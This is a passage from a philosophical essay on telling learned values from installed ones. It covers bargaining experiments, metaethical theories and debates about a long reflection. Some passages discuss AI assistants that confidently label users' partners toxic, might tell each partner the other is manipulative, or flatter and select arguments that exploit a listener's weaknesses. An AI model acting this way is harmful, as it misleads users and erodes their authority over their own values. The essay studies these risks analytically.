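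Babcock and Loewenstein's own review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), concludes that the bias causes impasses and results from selective evaluation of information. They also report that experimenters can reduce it, for example by having people list the weaknesses of their own case. The review includes a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, in which teachers' unions and school boards showed a similar bias. That evidence is weaker, since nobody assigned the sides at random and negotiators may say things for tactical reasons. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in the laboratory, and the original figures alone are not a reliable basis for estimating the size of the effect.

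In 2022 Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele published a field study of international debating competitions. These competitions assign each team at random to one side of a motion, so debaters try to win with a position they did not choose. When asked, debaters tended to believe the facts that suited their assigned side and were more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory work, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the researchers offered ten times as much money for accurate answers.

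These results support the story about the clerk, who knows which answer he would like before he opens the survey, as the volunteers in the first group did when they opened the file. They also suggest that the influence of a reward comes in degrees. The guesses of plaintiffs and defendants differed by less than a fifth of the sum at stake, so the contents of the file must have influenced them considerably. A value may likewise depend partly on the reward and partly on the thing valued.

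But the experiments concern facts, predictions and what would be fair in a particular case. The plaintiffs and defendants all still valued fairness, and nobody acquired a new value. We also can't learn from the experiments how long such effects last. They show that an interest can bias the considerations on which people base their values, but not that a reward could lead someone who cared nothing for forests to revere one.

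### A million and a half conversations

Conversations between people and AI systems are a newer place to look for changes of value, because the systems' makers can examine them in large numbers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with the assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models classified the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for computer code, and a second rated the remaining 110,233.

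The study rated, among other things, the *potential* for distorted value judgement. A conversation scored "none" if the assistant helped the user work out her own values, and "severe" if she systematically handed over her moral judgement, for instance by saying that she trusted only the assistant's ethical guidance. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones at about 1 in 210 and mild ones at about 1 in 70. In the most common pattern, the assistant confidently judged somebody's character. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, and the assistant told them a partner was toxic or manipulative.

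These rates measure how often people delegate a judgement. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the model also had to decide whether a distortion had actually happened. It could answer "yes" only if the user had adopted a value from the conversation and had later expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, because of the assistant's influence. The instructions exclude several things from distortion, including genuine moral learning, in which the user reflects on the assistant's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully, and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. The model could also answer "no" or "unknown", and genuine learning was only one of several grounds for "no", so we can't tell from the study how often people learned something about morality.

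Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgements in the whole sample, though they found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and regretted actions in 0.018 per cent. They warn against reading the zero as good news, because a user may regret a change without returning to the same conversation to say so, or may not notice it for years. The model's ability to detect actual value distortion was also untested. Its ratings of potential distortion came within one level of a person's 96 per cent of the time, but the researchers could find no example of actual value distortion to test it on. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they report lower approval where the model saw signs of actual value distortion, so it must have marked some cases there.

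This criterion would miss a value that someone had installed so well that it felt like the person's own. The researchers were trying to protect people's authority over their own values, which they think each person must discover for herself, so it makes sense that they ask whether a new view feels authentic. In their example, a user who believes that a forest matters might come under unnoticed pressure to accept that economic needs should override its protection, or the reverse. If the pressure worked badly, she would later say that she had felt talked into the view, and the model could count her case. But if it worked well, she would feel that the view was hers, and the model would have to answer "no" or "unknown".

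The criterion therefore identifies only failed attempts to install a value. Graduates of the school programme would say that their reverence expressed who they were, and Beth would say the same about philosophy after the brainwashing. According to the instructions, a feeling of clarity or relief is a sign of legitimate change, but the clerk presumably felt relieved when he came to agree with his friends.

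The criterion can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a man describes a family quarrel to an assistant and concludes that he has treated his brother unjustly for years. His friends laugh at him when he says so. The next day he tells the assistant that it made him feel guilty over nothing and that this isn't who he is. He adopted a moral view under the assistant's influence and then disowned it, so his case meets both conditions for distortion, although he may have been right the first time.

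Some of the other signs in the instructions are better because they concern how the change came about. A change counts as legitimate if the user pushed back and then arrived at a position that felt integrated, or if she changed her view because the assistant corrected a factual mistake. A researcher could add a version of the switched-reward test by describing the same quarrel to the assistant twice, once from each partner's point of view. If the assistant told each partner that the other was manipulative, its verdict depended on who was asking, and neither partner learned anything from it about the relationship. Users' approval would not reveal this. Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

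### A child praised for kindness

The switched-reward test gives the wrong answer about many ordinary upbringings. Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she is kind, and she becomes kind because she enjoys the praise. If they had praised her for winning arguments, she would have become quarrelsome. At six, her kindness reflects what her parents reward more than the value of kindness. But later she sits with a boy whom the others have left out, and sees how much difference it makes to him. Over the years she learns which kinds of help people welcome and which they find fussy. At fifteen she is kind because of what other people need, and praise for it embarrasses her.

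She has learned something, but the test gives the same answer as before, since different praise would still have given her different values. The test fails because it doesn't distinguish a reward that only gets someone to investigate a thing, as chocolate got Jane to sit through symphonies, from one that makes the thing seem good whatever it is like. Switching the reward would change the outcome in both cases. If Jane had promised herself chocolate for solving chess problems, she might now love chess and know nothing about symphonies. That doesn't mean she learned nothing about symphonies from the ones she did hear.

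The test also assumes that the reward can be separated from the object. The praise can be, and so can the council's peace, since the council could have sought it through a bridge instead. But the deep joy that people who love the forest find in walking there comes partly from the forest, so nobody could attach that joy to a car park without changing the car park or the people.

A better question is whether the value would survive both losing the reward and getting to know the valued thing better. This test allows a person to start from any motive. If the widow's neighbours had all forgiven her in the first year, she would have stopped singing and forgotten the forest, but by the fifth year her reverence no longer depends on them. The botanist would have passed before the society made her the forest's keeper, but her devotion would now fade without the post. Someone who had somehow come to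 love the demon's saucer of mud would find very little more to discover about it once the demon had gone.

Both parts of the question are necessary. A value can outlast its reward through habit alone, as when a retired soldier polishes his shoes every morning. Getting to know the thing isn't enough on its own either, because the reward may still be influencing what the person notices. The debaters heard an hour of good arguments against their side, but this did not undo the effect of being on it.

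A good test of whether the girl sees the point of kindness removes the praise without adding a punishment. If she stopped being kind at a new school where other children mocked her for it, that would not show that she had never seen the point, because the mockery might have stopped her. What she does when nobody will find out is better evidence, though still imperfect, since a child who has had years of praise may carry on praising herself.

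A value can also survive too easily for its survival to count in its favor. Robert Zajonc's experiments in the 1960s showed that people tend to like things more simply because they have met them often, so further acquaintance might strengthen a value even if the object doesn't merit it. The graduate who hears the report on the age of the oaks only as an insult would keep her reverence whatever she found out about the forest, so she doesn't pass the test by keeping it. The acquaintance has to include a real chance of disappointment, as the widow's did when the historians gave their date and she lost part of her reverence.

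The society could apply the repaired test to its own programme. It could stop the songs in half of its valleys, chosen by lot, and invite the graduates in every valley on walks with botanists and historians who had no stake in the answer. Ten years later, it could find out who still went to the forest when it rained, and ask them which of the songs' claims they no longer believed.

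## Learning values without independent moral facts

A graduate of the school programme can find out whether the oaks are eight hundred years old, because their age doesn't depend on what anyone believes. It is harder to see how she could find out whether they deserve reverence. Many philosophers think that worth depends on what people care about, or would care about. If they are right, we need an explanation of how she could learn a value or be wrong about one.

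### Trying 43

In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai's post about how humanity might slowly correct its own flaws, one reader compares finding out your true values to factorising a very large number. For a smaller example, suppose you are stuck looking for the prime factors of 2021, and a friend suggests trying 43. You divide and get exactly 47. Both numbers are prime, so you have finished. Now suppose your friend instead hypnotises you into believing that 2021 = 2 × 2. That belief fails when anyone checks it, because 2 × 2 is 4.

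Your friend changed your belief both times. When she suggested 43, your new belief depended on the division. If she had suggested 41, you would have had 12 left over and dropped the idea. Her motives don't matter, since 43 would still divide 2021 if someone had paid her to mention it. The hypnosis would have worked equally well with any other numbers.

The reader argued that even your best way of reflecting may leave out something crucial, so the values you reach by it may not be your true ones. Someone else replied that reflecting on values is different from factoring a number. The number 2021 has the same factors whatever method we use to look for them, so we can improve a method by checking how well it finds them. But on a broadly Humean view, the values a person reaches by reflecting are the goal, and there is nothing further for her reflection to find. The view is named after David Hume,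 who denied that reason can give us our ultimate ends.

The crudest view that rejects independent facts about worth leaves no room for learning. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a naive relativism on which an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. None of your moral attitudes could then be mistaken, so moral progress would be impossible and reflection would be unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the pupils would be right to revere the forest as soon as the songs took effect. Philosophers who deny independent moral facts usually want to avoid this result, and they have tried to explain in several ways how a person's values could be mistaken.

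### Moral realism

Moral realists think that whether the forest merits reverence doesn't depend on what anyone feels about it or would feel after reflecting, so they can use "learned" and "installed" in the most straightforward way. The joiner learned to revere the forest if he came to revere it because of features that make it worth revering. The songs installed reverence because they would have worked equally well if the forest had been worth nothing.

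For a realist, the forest's worth is a matter of fact, like whether 2021 is prime, but no procedure like division can settle it. People can look for longer, compare the forest with other places, and argue, but a realist has to explain why these methods should lead to the truth about worth. Sharon Street's evolutionary argument challenges whether realists can do so. Some realists answer that facts about worth are natural facts, for instance about what helps people to flourish, which we can investigate like any others. But somebody who thinks that old forests matter apart from human flourishing will not accept their evidence, and investigating flourishing won't show that she is wrong.

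Realism therefore gives "learned" a clear meaning but no easy way to apply it. A realist also has to accept that a whole society, like the hypnotised person, could be at ease with its values and completely wrong.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

On another approach, what is valuable for a person is what she would care about under ideal conditions. Nothing has worth independently of her, but her present attitudes can still be mistaken, because they might change under ideal conditions. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" views, since a fully informed version of the person advises her actual self, and traces them from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick to John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Loeb (1995) quotes Railton's version, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning.

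On this approach, a graduate has learned to revere the forest if what moved her would also move her under ideal conditions. The programme has installed her reverence if it would have done so whether or not she would care about the forest under those conditions.

Brandt worked out the conditions in most detail, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which does not require a therapist. The person repeatedly confronts her desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt excludes influence from anybody's prestige, evaluative language, extrinsic reward or punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.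 According to Sennett, Brandt excluded these because each could bring in values from outside, and he wanted only facts and logic to have an effect.

These exclusions would rule out most of the school programme, where respected teachers led the children in songs of praise, as well as the widow's hope of peace and the clerk's hope of company. So Brandt seems able to separate learned values from installed ones without any independent facts about worth. A graduate's reverence is irrational if it would not survive her dwelling repeatedly on the facts that the oaks date from 1880 and that the council was only trying to prevent feuds.

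But she might also keep her reverence because nothing could now change it. Brandt admitted that some desires would resist the whole process because people had "so firmly learned" them at an early age. "By my definition," he wrote, "these qualify as rational." The pupils started singing at seven, and the more thoroughly the council instills reverence in them, the more likely that reverence is to be rational by Brandt's standard. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's craving also counts as rational if it persists after he has lost his job, family and friends and knows exactly why.

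Sennett suggests that we could sort desires into three classes instead of two. Brandt's process would weaken or remove irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and leave non-rational ones unchanged. This suits the forest example better. A reverence that no fact could alter would be non-rational, while the widow's interest in lichens, which grew as she learned more about them, would be rational.

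Allan Gibbard's objection applies to Sennett's classes as well as to Brandt's. He pointed out that vivid information can change what someone wants without giving him a reason for the change. Suppose the joiner has come to love the forest, and every evening a jealous friend shows him an accurate film, without commentary, of maggots at work in a dead deer. After a month the joiner feels sick whenever he goes near the trees, and he stops going. Repeated, vivid exposure to facts about the forest has ended his love of it, but he already knew that animals die there, and he has learned nothing that counts against the forest.

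Brandt can't answer that the film is irrelevant, because he counts information as relevant if having it in mind would change what the person wants, and the film did. Adrian Piper similarly objects in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation, and so distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. A defender could say that the joiner should keep watching until the nausea passes, as it does for most medical students. His love of the forest might then return, but whether he was right to love it should not depend on how easily he gets nauseated.

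Velleman (1988) found a related difficulty in Brandt's demand for vividness. We can represent the same facts in words, pictures or diagrams, and they move us differently in each form. The survey of the forest might bore a citizen as a table of species but delight her as a set of drawings. There may be no single form that is ideally vivid, and so no single answer to what she would want after taking in all the facts.

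### Why idealise?

We have good reason to read a watch in bright light, because our readings are then most likely to match the time. In *Why idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) points out that people who believe in independent facts about value can justify appealing to ideal conditions in the same way. They can ask what a calm and informed person would think of a forest because she is more likely to be right about its value. Enoch argues that this justification is not available to philosophers who think her response is what gives the forest its value. If her responses don't track an independent fact, it is unclear why her informed response should have more authority than her uninformed one.

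Such a philosopher could say that idealising gives better results. Williams's gin drinker wants to drink the petrol in his glass because he thinks it is gin, and nobody wants to count that desire. But adding ideal conditions only because the theory gives the wrong answers without them seems ad hoc. David Sobel replied that there is a better rationale which doesn't assume independent values, but Enoch was not persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. One natural rationale is that information corrects the gin drinker's mistake by his own standards. This works well for the petrol, and for the charter that described another wood, since the citizens wanted to revere an ancient forest. But it gives us no reason to prefer the joiner's desires from before the film to those from after it, or the reverse.

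In "On the Limits of Idealized Values", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which ideal conditions we should choose. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Whether egoism is right for you then depends on whether your idealised self reads the book. You will probably think of the conversion as brainwashing before you read the book, and as an insight afterwards.

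Carlsmith considers a test, similar to the definition of an installed value, on which we should distrust a method of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content was. He notes that people come to love their home towns in roughly this way, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there. But the novel might work only because of its content, in which case it would pass the test. The usual argument for the test is that methods that fail it don't track the truth, but this doesn't help someone who thinks there is no independent truth to track.

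Full information is the obvious condition to start with, but a person's values may end up different depending on the order in which she learns things. Rosati doubts that anyone could be as fully informed as full-information views require, because some lives make sense only to people of a certain character. A man who loves company may be unable to appreciate a hermit's life without losing his ability to appreciate his own. Full information also leaves conflicts between desires unsettled. A joiner who wants both to protect oaks and to make furniture from them may know everything about oak and still not know which desire should give way.

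Letting each person reflect in whatever way she actually favours would put her ideas about how to reflect beyond criticism, though they may conflict too. A graduate might favour a way of reflecting that forbids questioning the songs. If we say that she would reject it if she were better informed, we are idealising her again, and we still need to know how to do it. It also isn't enough that she would approve of the procedure after going through it, since Beth might well recommend brainwashing.

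Different procedures may still agree about a great deal. Carlsmith is confident, for example, that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to devote his life to eating bricks. If nearly every reasonable way of reflecting would remove a value, someone who holds the idealising view can still say the value is a mistake. Where the procedures disagree, Carlsmith thinks our hypothetical selves can only advise us, and we have to choose which to trust. The altruist with the novel may then have no way to find out whether egoism would be an insight for her. This is more worrying for someone who has spent thirty years looking after other people than for someone who has no firm convictions to lose.

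### What follows from one's own standpoint

Constructivists such as Street think that value depends on what follows from a person's own evaluative standpoint, meaning all her judgements about what matters. Roughly, the widow is right that the lichens are a reason for her to cherish the forest if that judgement survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. She can be wrong about a reason because she may not have noticed what her other judgements imply.

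On this view, the two farmers who took shelter in the same hut are an example of learning. They hated each other, but both had always admired courage, so when each saw that the other was brave, his own values supported respecting him. A value is installed, by contrast, if the same process would have produced it whether or not the rest of the person's standpoint supported it. The view also preserves the difference between the two kinds of reason. If the widow thinks peace matters, her standpoint supports making herself revere the forest, but that doesn't make the forest worth revering, even by her own standards.

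But a process can change a person's standpoint along with the value. Beth's devotion to philosophy now passes scrutiny from all her other judgements, so the constructivist will want to judge the change from her earlier standpoint. This gives the right answer about Beth but causes a problem when someone starts with bad values. Street accepts that a person whose values were coherent and entirely cruel would be making no mistake. If he became kind, he would not have learned anything unless something in his earlier standpoint had already supported kindness. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, hope to avoid this problem by arguing that everyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people.

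One participant in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, who is sympathetic to Humean constructivism, would call his values his true ones if he reached them by reflecting in a way he endorses. He thinks that where it isn't yet settled how he should reflect, it is up to him to settle it, so he is partly making himself and partly discovering himself. This is an appealing description of the joiner, who doesn't know what sort of person he will be after a year of winter walks. It also fits members of the cult that teaches the love of jazz, if they endorse what the cult is doing to them.

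### Calling a value learned

Expressivists instead ask what people are doing when they call an attitude warranted. On Gibbard's (1990) theory, to call reverence for the forest rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. As Sinnott-Armstrong (1993) explains, Gibbard doesn't give conditions under which such a judgement is true. He analyses what it is to judge something rational, not what it is for something to be rational. He also denies that there are normative facts, but someone could accept that claim while rejecting his analysis.

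On this approach, "learned" is partly a normative word. A psychologist could record everything that happened to the girl who looked at the lichens through a magnifying glass, including what she noticed and how her feelings changed. Someone who adds that she learned to value the forest is also endorsing the considerations that moved her. Someone who calls the other pupils' reverence installed is saying that the process would have worked whatever the forest was like, and is also endorsing norms on which some of the forest's features matter. Two people could therefore agree about a pupil's entire history and still disagree about whether she learned anything, and they would be disagreeing in attitude rather than about a fact.

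Expressivists also need to explain how someone can think that her own values may be wrong. Simon Blackburn suggests she is thinking that some improvement, such as more information or greater sensitivity, might change her mind. Andy Egan objected that she then can't doubt any value that would survive everything she counts as an improvement, though she can doubt other people's. A graduate might be in this position if the songs had also taught her what counts as an improvement. She would think that people who lose their reverence have become coarser, so their change of heart would never give her a reason to doubt her own reverence.

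### The circle

Egan's difficulty is about expressivism, but the graduate's difficulty arises on all four views. It is easiest to see in steps.

1. To tell whether someone learned a value, we have to tell whether the considerations that moved her bear on the worth of its object.
2. To tell that, we need a view of what makes such objects worth valuing.
3. That view is one of our values, or depends on them, and it also has a history.
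4. To tell whether we learned that view, we have to go back to step 1.

Suppose the people across the border grew up believing that a place is holy if those who honour it live in peace. When they hear that feuds have halved, they take this as evidence that the forest is holy, which for them is a right-kind reason to revere it. They think counting lichens is irrelevant. We can't use our own division of reasons into right and wrong kinds to show them that theirs is mistaken.

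Part of the question has a neutral answer. Anyone can investigate whether a person's reverence would have been different in a forest without lichens, because this is a question about causes. But the answer is relevant only if lichens matter. The walker who ticks off entries in her booklet also responds to features of the forest, since she will walk a long way for a listed oak. We think she has lost something because we think the ferns she hurries past are worth stopping for.

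None of the four views lets us assess our values without relying on values, norms or judgements we already have. Realists have to rely on their own judgements to find the independent facts, and idealisers need values to choose the ideal conditions. Constructivists start from within a standpoint, and expressivists start from norms they already accept. Taking fittingness as basic doesn't help, because we still have to judge which features make reverence fitting. Gibbard (2007) observes that we rely on intuitions both for the starting points of reasoning and for judging what follows immediately from what. If so, a person who distrusted all her intuitions could not reason her way back to trusting any of them.

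### Rebuilding the ship

The Vienna Circle philosopher Otto Neurath compared people improving their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put it into dry dock to start again with the best materials. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. Rawls described a similar method in ethics, called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together, and no part is immune from change.

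The widow did this when she relied on her trust in the historians to revise her reverence. She could also revise her view of what bears on worth. She might ask why the trees' age mattered to her, and notice that she doesn't admire a feud more because it has lasted three hundred years. Perhaps she prized an ancient oak because nobody could replace it in her lifetime. She would then treat age as a sign that something is hard to replace rather than as a reason in itself, and she would care more about other things that are hard to replace. She would have changed how she sorts reasons into the right and wrong kind, using only values she already had.

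So checking values against each other can be useful even though it is circular. It would be pointless if each value could be checked only against itself, but the widow used her opinion of feuds to test her opinion of oaks, and the council's songs did not mention the age of feuds. The check could also have had the opposite result if she had found that she valued old things of every kind.

Revising values one at a time, using the rest to judge each one, is less reassuring when the same process instilled most of them. If that process also shaped how people judge values, they may carefully replace each faulty value with another faulty one. Beth is in this position, and so is a fifth-generation graduate whose teachers taught her both to revere the forest and to distrust people who don't. They need help from someone with a different history. Other people chose the foreign visitor's values too,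 but hers are unlikely to have the same faults.

Changing gradually doesn't remove this risk. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested improving ourselves in small steps, with each version of us choosing the next, rather than trying to imagine a perfect judge. This is sensible for obvious defects such as exhaustion or fear, since a rested person is probably better placed than a tired one to decide what to do next. But as the reader admitted, the easy improvements run out, and we still face the hard questions about which kind of improvement is best. A series of small changes can also produce a person the first version would have done anything to avoid becoming, even though every version was content with the next.

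Neurath compared revising our beliefs to rebuilding a ship at sea, but it is unclear what would count as the ship sinking when we revise our values. A physicist whose theory is wrong will sooner or later make a false prediction. Someone with a bad value may have reason to reconsider it if it leaves her bored, ashamed or lonely, or if she meets people whom it harms. But a bad value can also be comfortable for everyone whose opinion she hears. Moreover, two groups that started with different values could each revise them carefully and end up with almost nothing in common. A realist will say that at most one group is right where they disagree, while a constructivist like Street can say that neither has made a mistake. So we can accept Neurath's image without knowing whether careful revision brings our values closer to independent moral facts.

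Even the people across the border can correct some of their views. They could learn that feuds also halved in a valley where the school songs were about an ancient bridge. They have never thought of bridges as holy, so they will have to change something. They may decide that peace is a poor sign of holiness and that singing together calms people down, whatever the song is about. Or they may decide that the bridge is holy.

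## Moral growth and corruption in a long reflection

The people across the border, who may end up calling a bridge holy, have only a few years of evidence, while a long reflection would give them centuries. If people go wrong about values mainly because they have had too little time to think, the extra time should help. But if something rewards them for holding certain values, for reasons unrelated to what those values are about, that reward will also have centuries to influence them.

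### Dai's list and Ord's reply

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted on 24 July 2026, Wei Dai proposes a "Long Self-Correction" as an alternative to the long reflection. He argues that people are currently too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, and that fixing the flaws will take a long process, which may fail. He does not think lack of time is the main problem.

Dai lists eight human flaws. Several concern philosophy: we have no moral theory that works, we are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, we don't realise how bad we are, and we don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve. Two concern status. Dai writes that human morality is in practice "a kind of status game" that discourages careful philosophy in most places. He also thinks much of human motivation is a wish for power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense,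 and that people planning for the long-term future hardly ever discuss this. He adds that we are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or plausible philosophical arguments, such as Objectivism and dialectical materialism. Finally, we underestimate how these flaws interact, so we trust partial solutions too much.

Dai asserts most of this without much argument. He cites FTX as an example of overconfidence. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder wanted to do as much good as possible and whose collapse did great harm. One reader replied that FTX looked more like a case of fraud and bad incentives.

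Ord replied in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he doesn't see the two ideas as alternatives. He takes Dai's list to describe how people would have to change during a long reflection, and he would add scientific knowledge of what humanity can achieve and what it would have to give up to do so. He already thinks of the long reflection as continuing the messy process in philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved morality over thousands of years. He would be cautious about giving it a formal structure, since this could make it easier to get stuck.

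Dai was surprised that they agreed so much, but suggested that they might still differ about the order of events. Ord puts existential security, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low, before the long reflection. Dai thinks that humanity won't be secure until the correction is mostly complete, because even without wars or plagues, people could drift into values they would never escape, or end the process early because they were too sure of themselves. Ord concedes that his order is a simplification but still thinks it is roughly right, because we should deal with urgent dangers before we settle down to think. The EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* gives another reason to doubt a strict order, which is that measures that reduce the risk of catastrophe often also reduce the range of futures left to choose from.

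Ord is less worried than Dai, partly because he expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them. Slowness helps when people can recognise a trap, but it could also make the trap harder to notice, because nobody lives long enough to see the whole of a change in values that takes five generations.

Both men base their hopes on past moral progress, which Dai calls mysterious. Another reader thought incentives explained it. Public kindness has always earned trust, and cameras have raised the reward for it. Rich people today can do without slaves because machines do most of the work. If this is the whole explanation, the progress was motivated value change, and it could reverse when the incentives do. But machines may also have removed a motive for dismissing the arguments against slavery. A landowner who needs his slaves has a strong interest in finding those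 arguments weak, while his grandson, who needs none, can weigh them more fairly. In that case, people would still have learned from the arguments that slavery was wrong, and the incentives would explain why they learned it when they did.

### What could reward a conviction

Status usually influences people without their considering it as a reason. In *Your Deepest Value is Adaption*, the economist Robin Hanson describes someone who was not especially keen on music until others praised him for being musical. Years later he regards the praise as incidental and music as one of his fundamental values, though his interest would probably fade if the attention stopped. This is an illustration, not a study, but it is easy to recognise. Status is an unnoticed motive for him. It would be a wrong-kind reason for an ambitious villager who decided to revere the forest to get a seat of honour. For children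 who grow up imitating whoever sits there, it would be merely a cause.

A society can also give status for good inquiry. If the historian who corrected the date of the oaks gets the seat of honour, other people will want to find mistakes, and ambition will keep them looking as chocolate kept Jane listening to symphonies. The important question is whether society honours people for reaching a certain conclusion or for investigating well. One of Dai's readers argued that status may be what gets most people to do anything at all, and that removing it could do more harm than good.

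The council's reason for the school programme was social peace. During a long reflection, this motive would often take the form of impatience with people who still disagree. Peace is a good reason for both sides of a lasting quarrel to accept a compromise about what to *do*, such as felling half the timber, but it is a wrong-kind reason for either side to change its mind about what the forest is worth. People may find this distinction hard to maintain, because it is uncomfortable to spend one's life carrying out an agreement one thinks is wrong, and the easiest way to end the discomfort is to start thinking the agreement is right. They would not notice that motive, though this is an inference that no experiment has confirmed over generations.

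If people's views never converge, the conciliation that Ord would settle for creates another pressure, because it can reward people for adopting more extreme views. Suppose two valleys have to agree on how much of a forest to leave standing. People in the upper valley sincerely think 40 per cent is right, people in the lower valley think 60, and they split the difference at 50. If the upper valley brings up its children to think 20 per cent is right, the next settlement will be 40. The lower valley can respond by teaching its children 80, which brings the settlement back to 50. If this continues until the valleys reach 0 and 100, the settlement will still be 50, but both valleys will hold extreme views with no new evidence for them.

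The advantage in bargaining is a wrong-kind reason for the elders who plan the lessons, while for the children it is only a cause of the values they come to hold. It could also motivate adults without their noticing, as the experiments with plaintiffs and defendants suggest. But those experiments covered a single session, so the escalation between the valleys is conjecture.

Some values spread because of what they lead their holders to do, without rewarding anybody. Suppose one version of reverence for a forest involves looking at it, and another involves teaching its songs to every child one meets. On average, each looker passes the value on to one person in the next generation, and each singer to 1.2. If one reverent person in a hundred starts as a singer, the singers will outnumber the lookers after 26 generations, or about 650 years. After a thousand years, they will make up about 94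 per cent of the total. Everyone may be sincere and disinterested, so looking for a wrong-kind reason or a hidden motive will turn up nothing. The change has a mere cause, since the singing version would spread just as fast if the forest did not merit reverence. One reader of Hanson's blog feared that during a long reflection the ideas that are best at replicating would come to dominate in this way.

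Advisers are the hardest case to classify. A human or AI adviser can argue for a value using only right-kind reasons, which are considerations about the thing valued. But an adviser with a thousand arguments can choose the three that will persuade a particular listener, and then her weaknesses may explain her change of mind better than the merits of the arguments do. An adviser that flatters her also gives her an unnoticed motive to keep agreeing.

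The danger grows if everybody consults the same few advisers. A reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that moral progress comes from ideas passing through a large network of people who have different blind spots and point out each other's errors. If society handed much of its thinking to AI systems, a few sources could dominate the network, each producing an enormous amount of text with little variety. A mistake in one of them would then reach nearly everyone, including the people who might have corrected it.

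### Hanson's argument for adaptive values

Hanson thinks a culture's members have reason to care about its survival when they choose their values, and he does not see the spread of values as merely a source of error. In *Our Big Oops*, he says that humanity's great power is cultural evolution, in which people copy each other's behaviour and cultures that copy badly die out. He compares it to steering a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and correct errors quickly enough for the road and the speed.

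Hanson thinks selection kept cultures adaptive three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures that changed slowly, and when one went wrong, war, famine or disease soon led its neighbours to replace it. Now the world changes much faster, one elite culture dominates, activists change its norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival, and cultures hardly ever die out. Businesses and inventions still compete, but norms that nobody can easily change alone are probably drifting into what he calls maladaptation. Low fertility is his most plausible example. He expects small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish, who have been doubling every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries, and then to grow rich and repeat the process.

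Together with *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive*, this gives an argument that applies to people with almost any values:

1. A goal can shape the distant future only if people, or other creatures, still hold it then.
2. They will not be there to hold it unless they are adaptive enough to last in competition with others.
3. The shared norms of the dominant culture are probably becoming less adaptive.
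4. So anyone who wants her goals to last has a reason to make her culture's values more adaptive.

As Hanson puts it, "maladaptive lineages go away."

The third step is the most open to doubt, because people disagree about whether the changes he lists are failures or benefits of being rich and safe. The rest of the argument is strong. Adaptiveness is useful for nearly everything else a culture might want, including a long reflection, which even a wise society would not survive to finish if it had no children. The argument therefore gives an ordinary object-given reason to value adaptiveness as a means.

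But Hanson's argument does not give right-kind reasons for whichever values turn out to be adaptive. Suppose couples in a valley that reveres the forest have two children on average, while couples in a valley that despises it have four. This difference has no bearing on what the forest is like. It also gives people in the first valley no reason to despise the forest, at least if they want their community to survive in order to protect it. They have a reason to want more children, or to win over some of their neighbours' children. If their community could last only by coming to despise the forest, Hanson's argument would not help them, because the goal they wanted to preserve would be gone.

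Hanson sometimes makes a stronger claim that would fill this gap. In *Your Deepest Value is Adaption*, he argues that the music lover's taste depended on a context he has forgotten, and that the same is true of the values we see as part of who we are. The slowest and largest processes that shape our choices are genetic and cultural evolution, he reasons, so adaptation best deserves to be called our deepest value. One reader objected that the example shows at most that the music lover's core value was status. Another said that adaptation is a mechanism for sorting values and not itself a value. The second objection seems right, since arithmetic explains why the singing version of reverence took over even though the singers do not value arithmetic.

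Hanson could answer that we need some way to choose among our origins. In a passage quoted in *disentangling our terminal and instrumental values*, he asks which of the causes that made us we should embrace and which we should reject as random errors. He describes two extremes in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. One is to embrace every accident that ever influenced us, and the other is to see ourselves mainly as products of natural selection and try to go on winning. The difference between learned and installed values suggests that we could instead embrace the influences that depended on what things were like. The widow can keep what she learned from the lichens and treat her old quarrel as an accident. This answer relies on her view of which features matter, so it faces the same circularity as every account of learning values. But Hanson's answer also relies on a value, the wish to go on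 winning.

Hanson and Callard discuss this problem in *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Hanson says that we picked up our beliefs and values quickly and sloppily, so we should be open to replacing almost any of them, and that we could start where our values are inconsistent. Callard replies that consistency is itself a value. Hanson agrees, and adds that we question beliefs in the same way. Callard thinks we can also improve our values by coming to care more fully about something we already value, and that other things may then matter less to us. On this account, the widow lost interest in her neighbours' opinions because she came to care more about lichens, without finding an argument against that interest.

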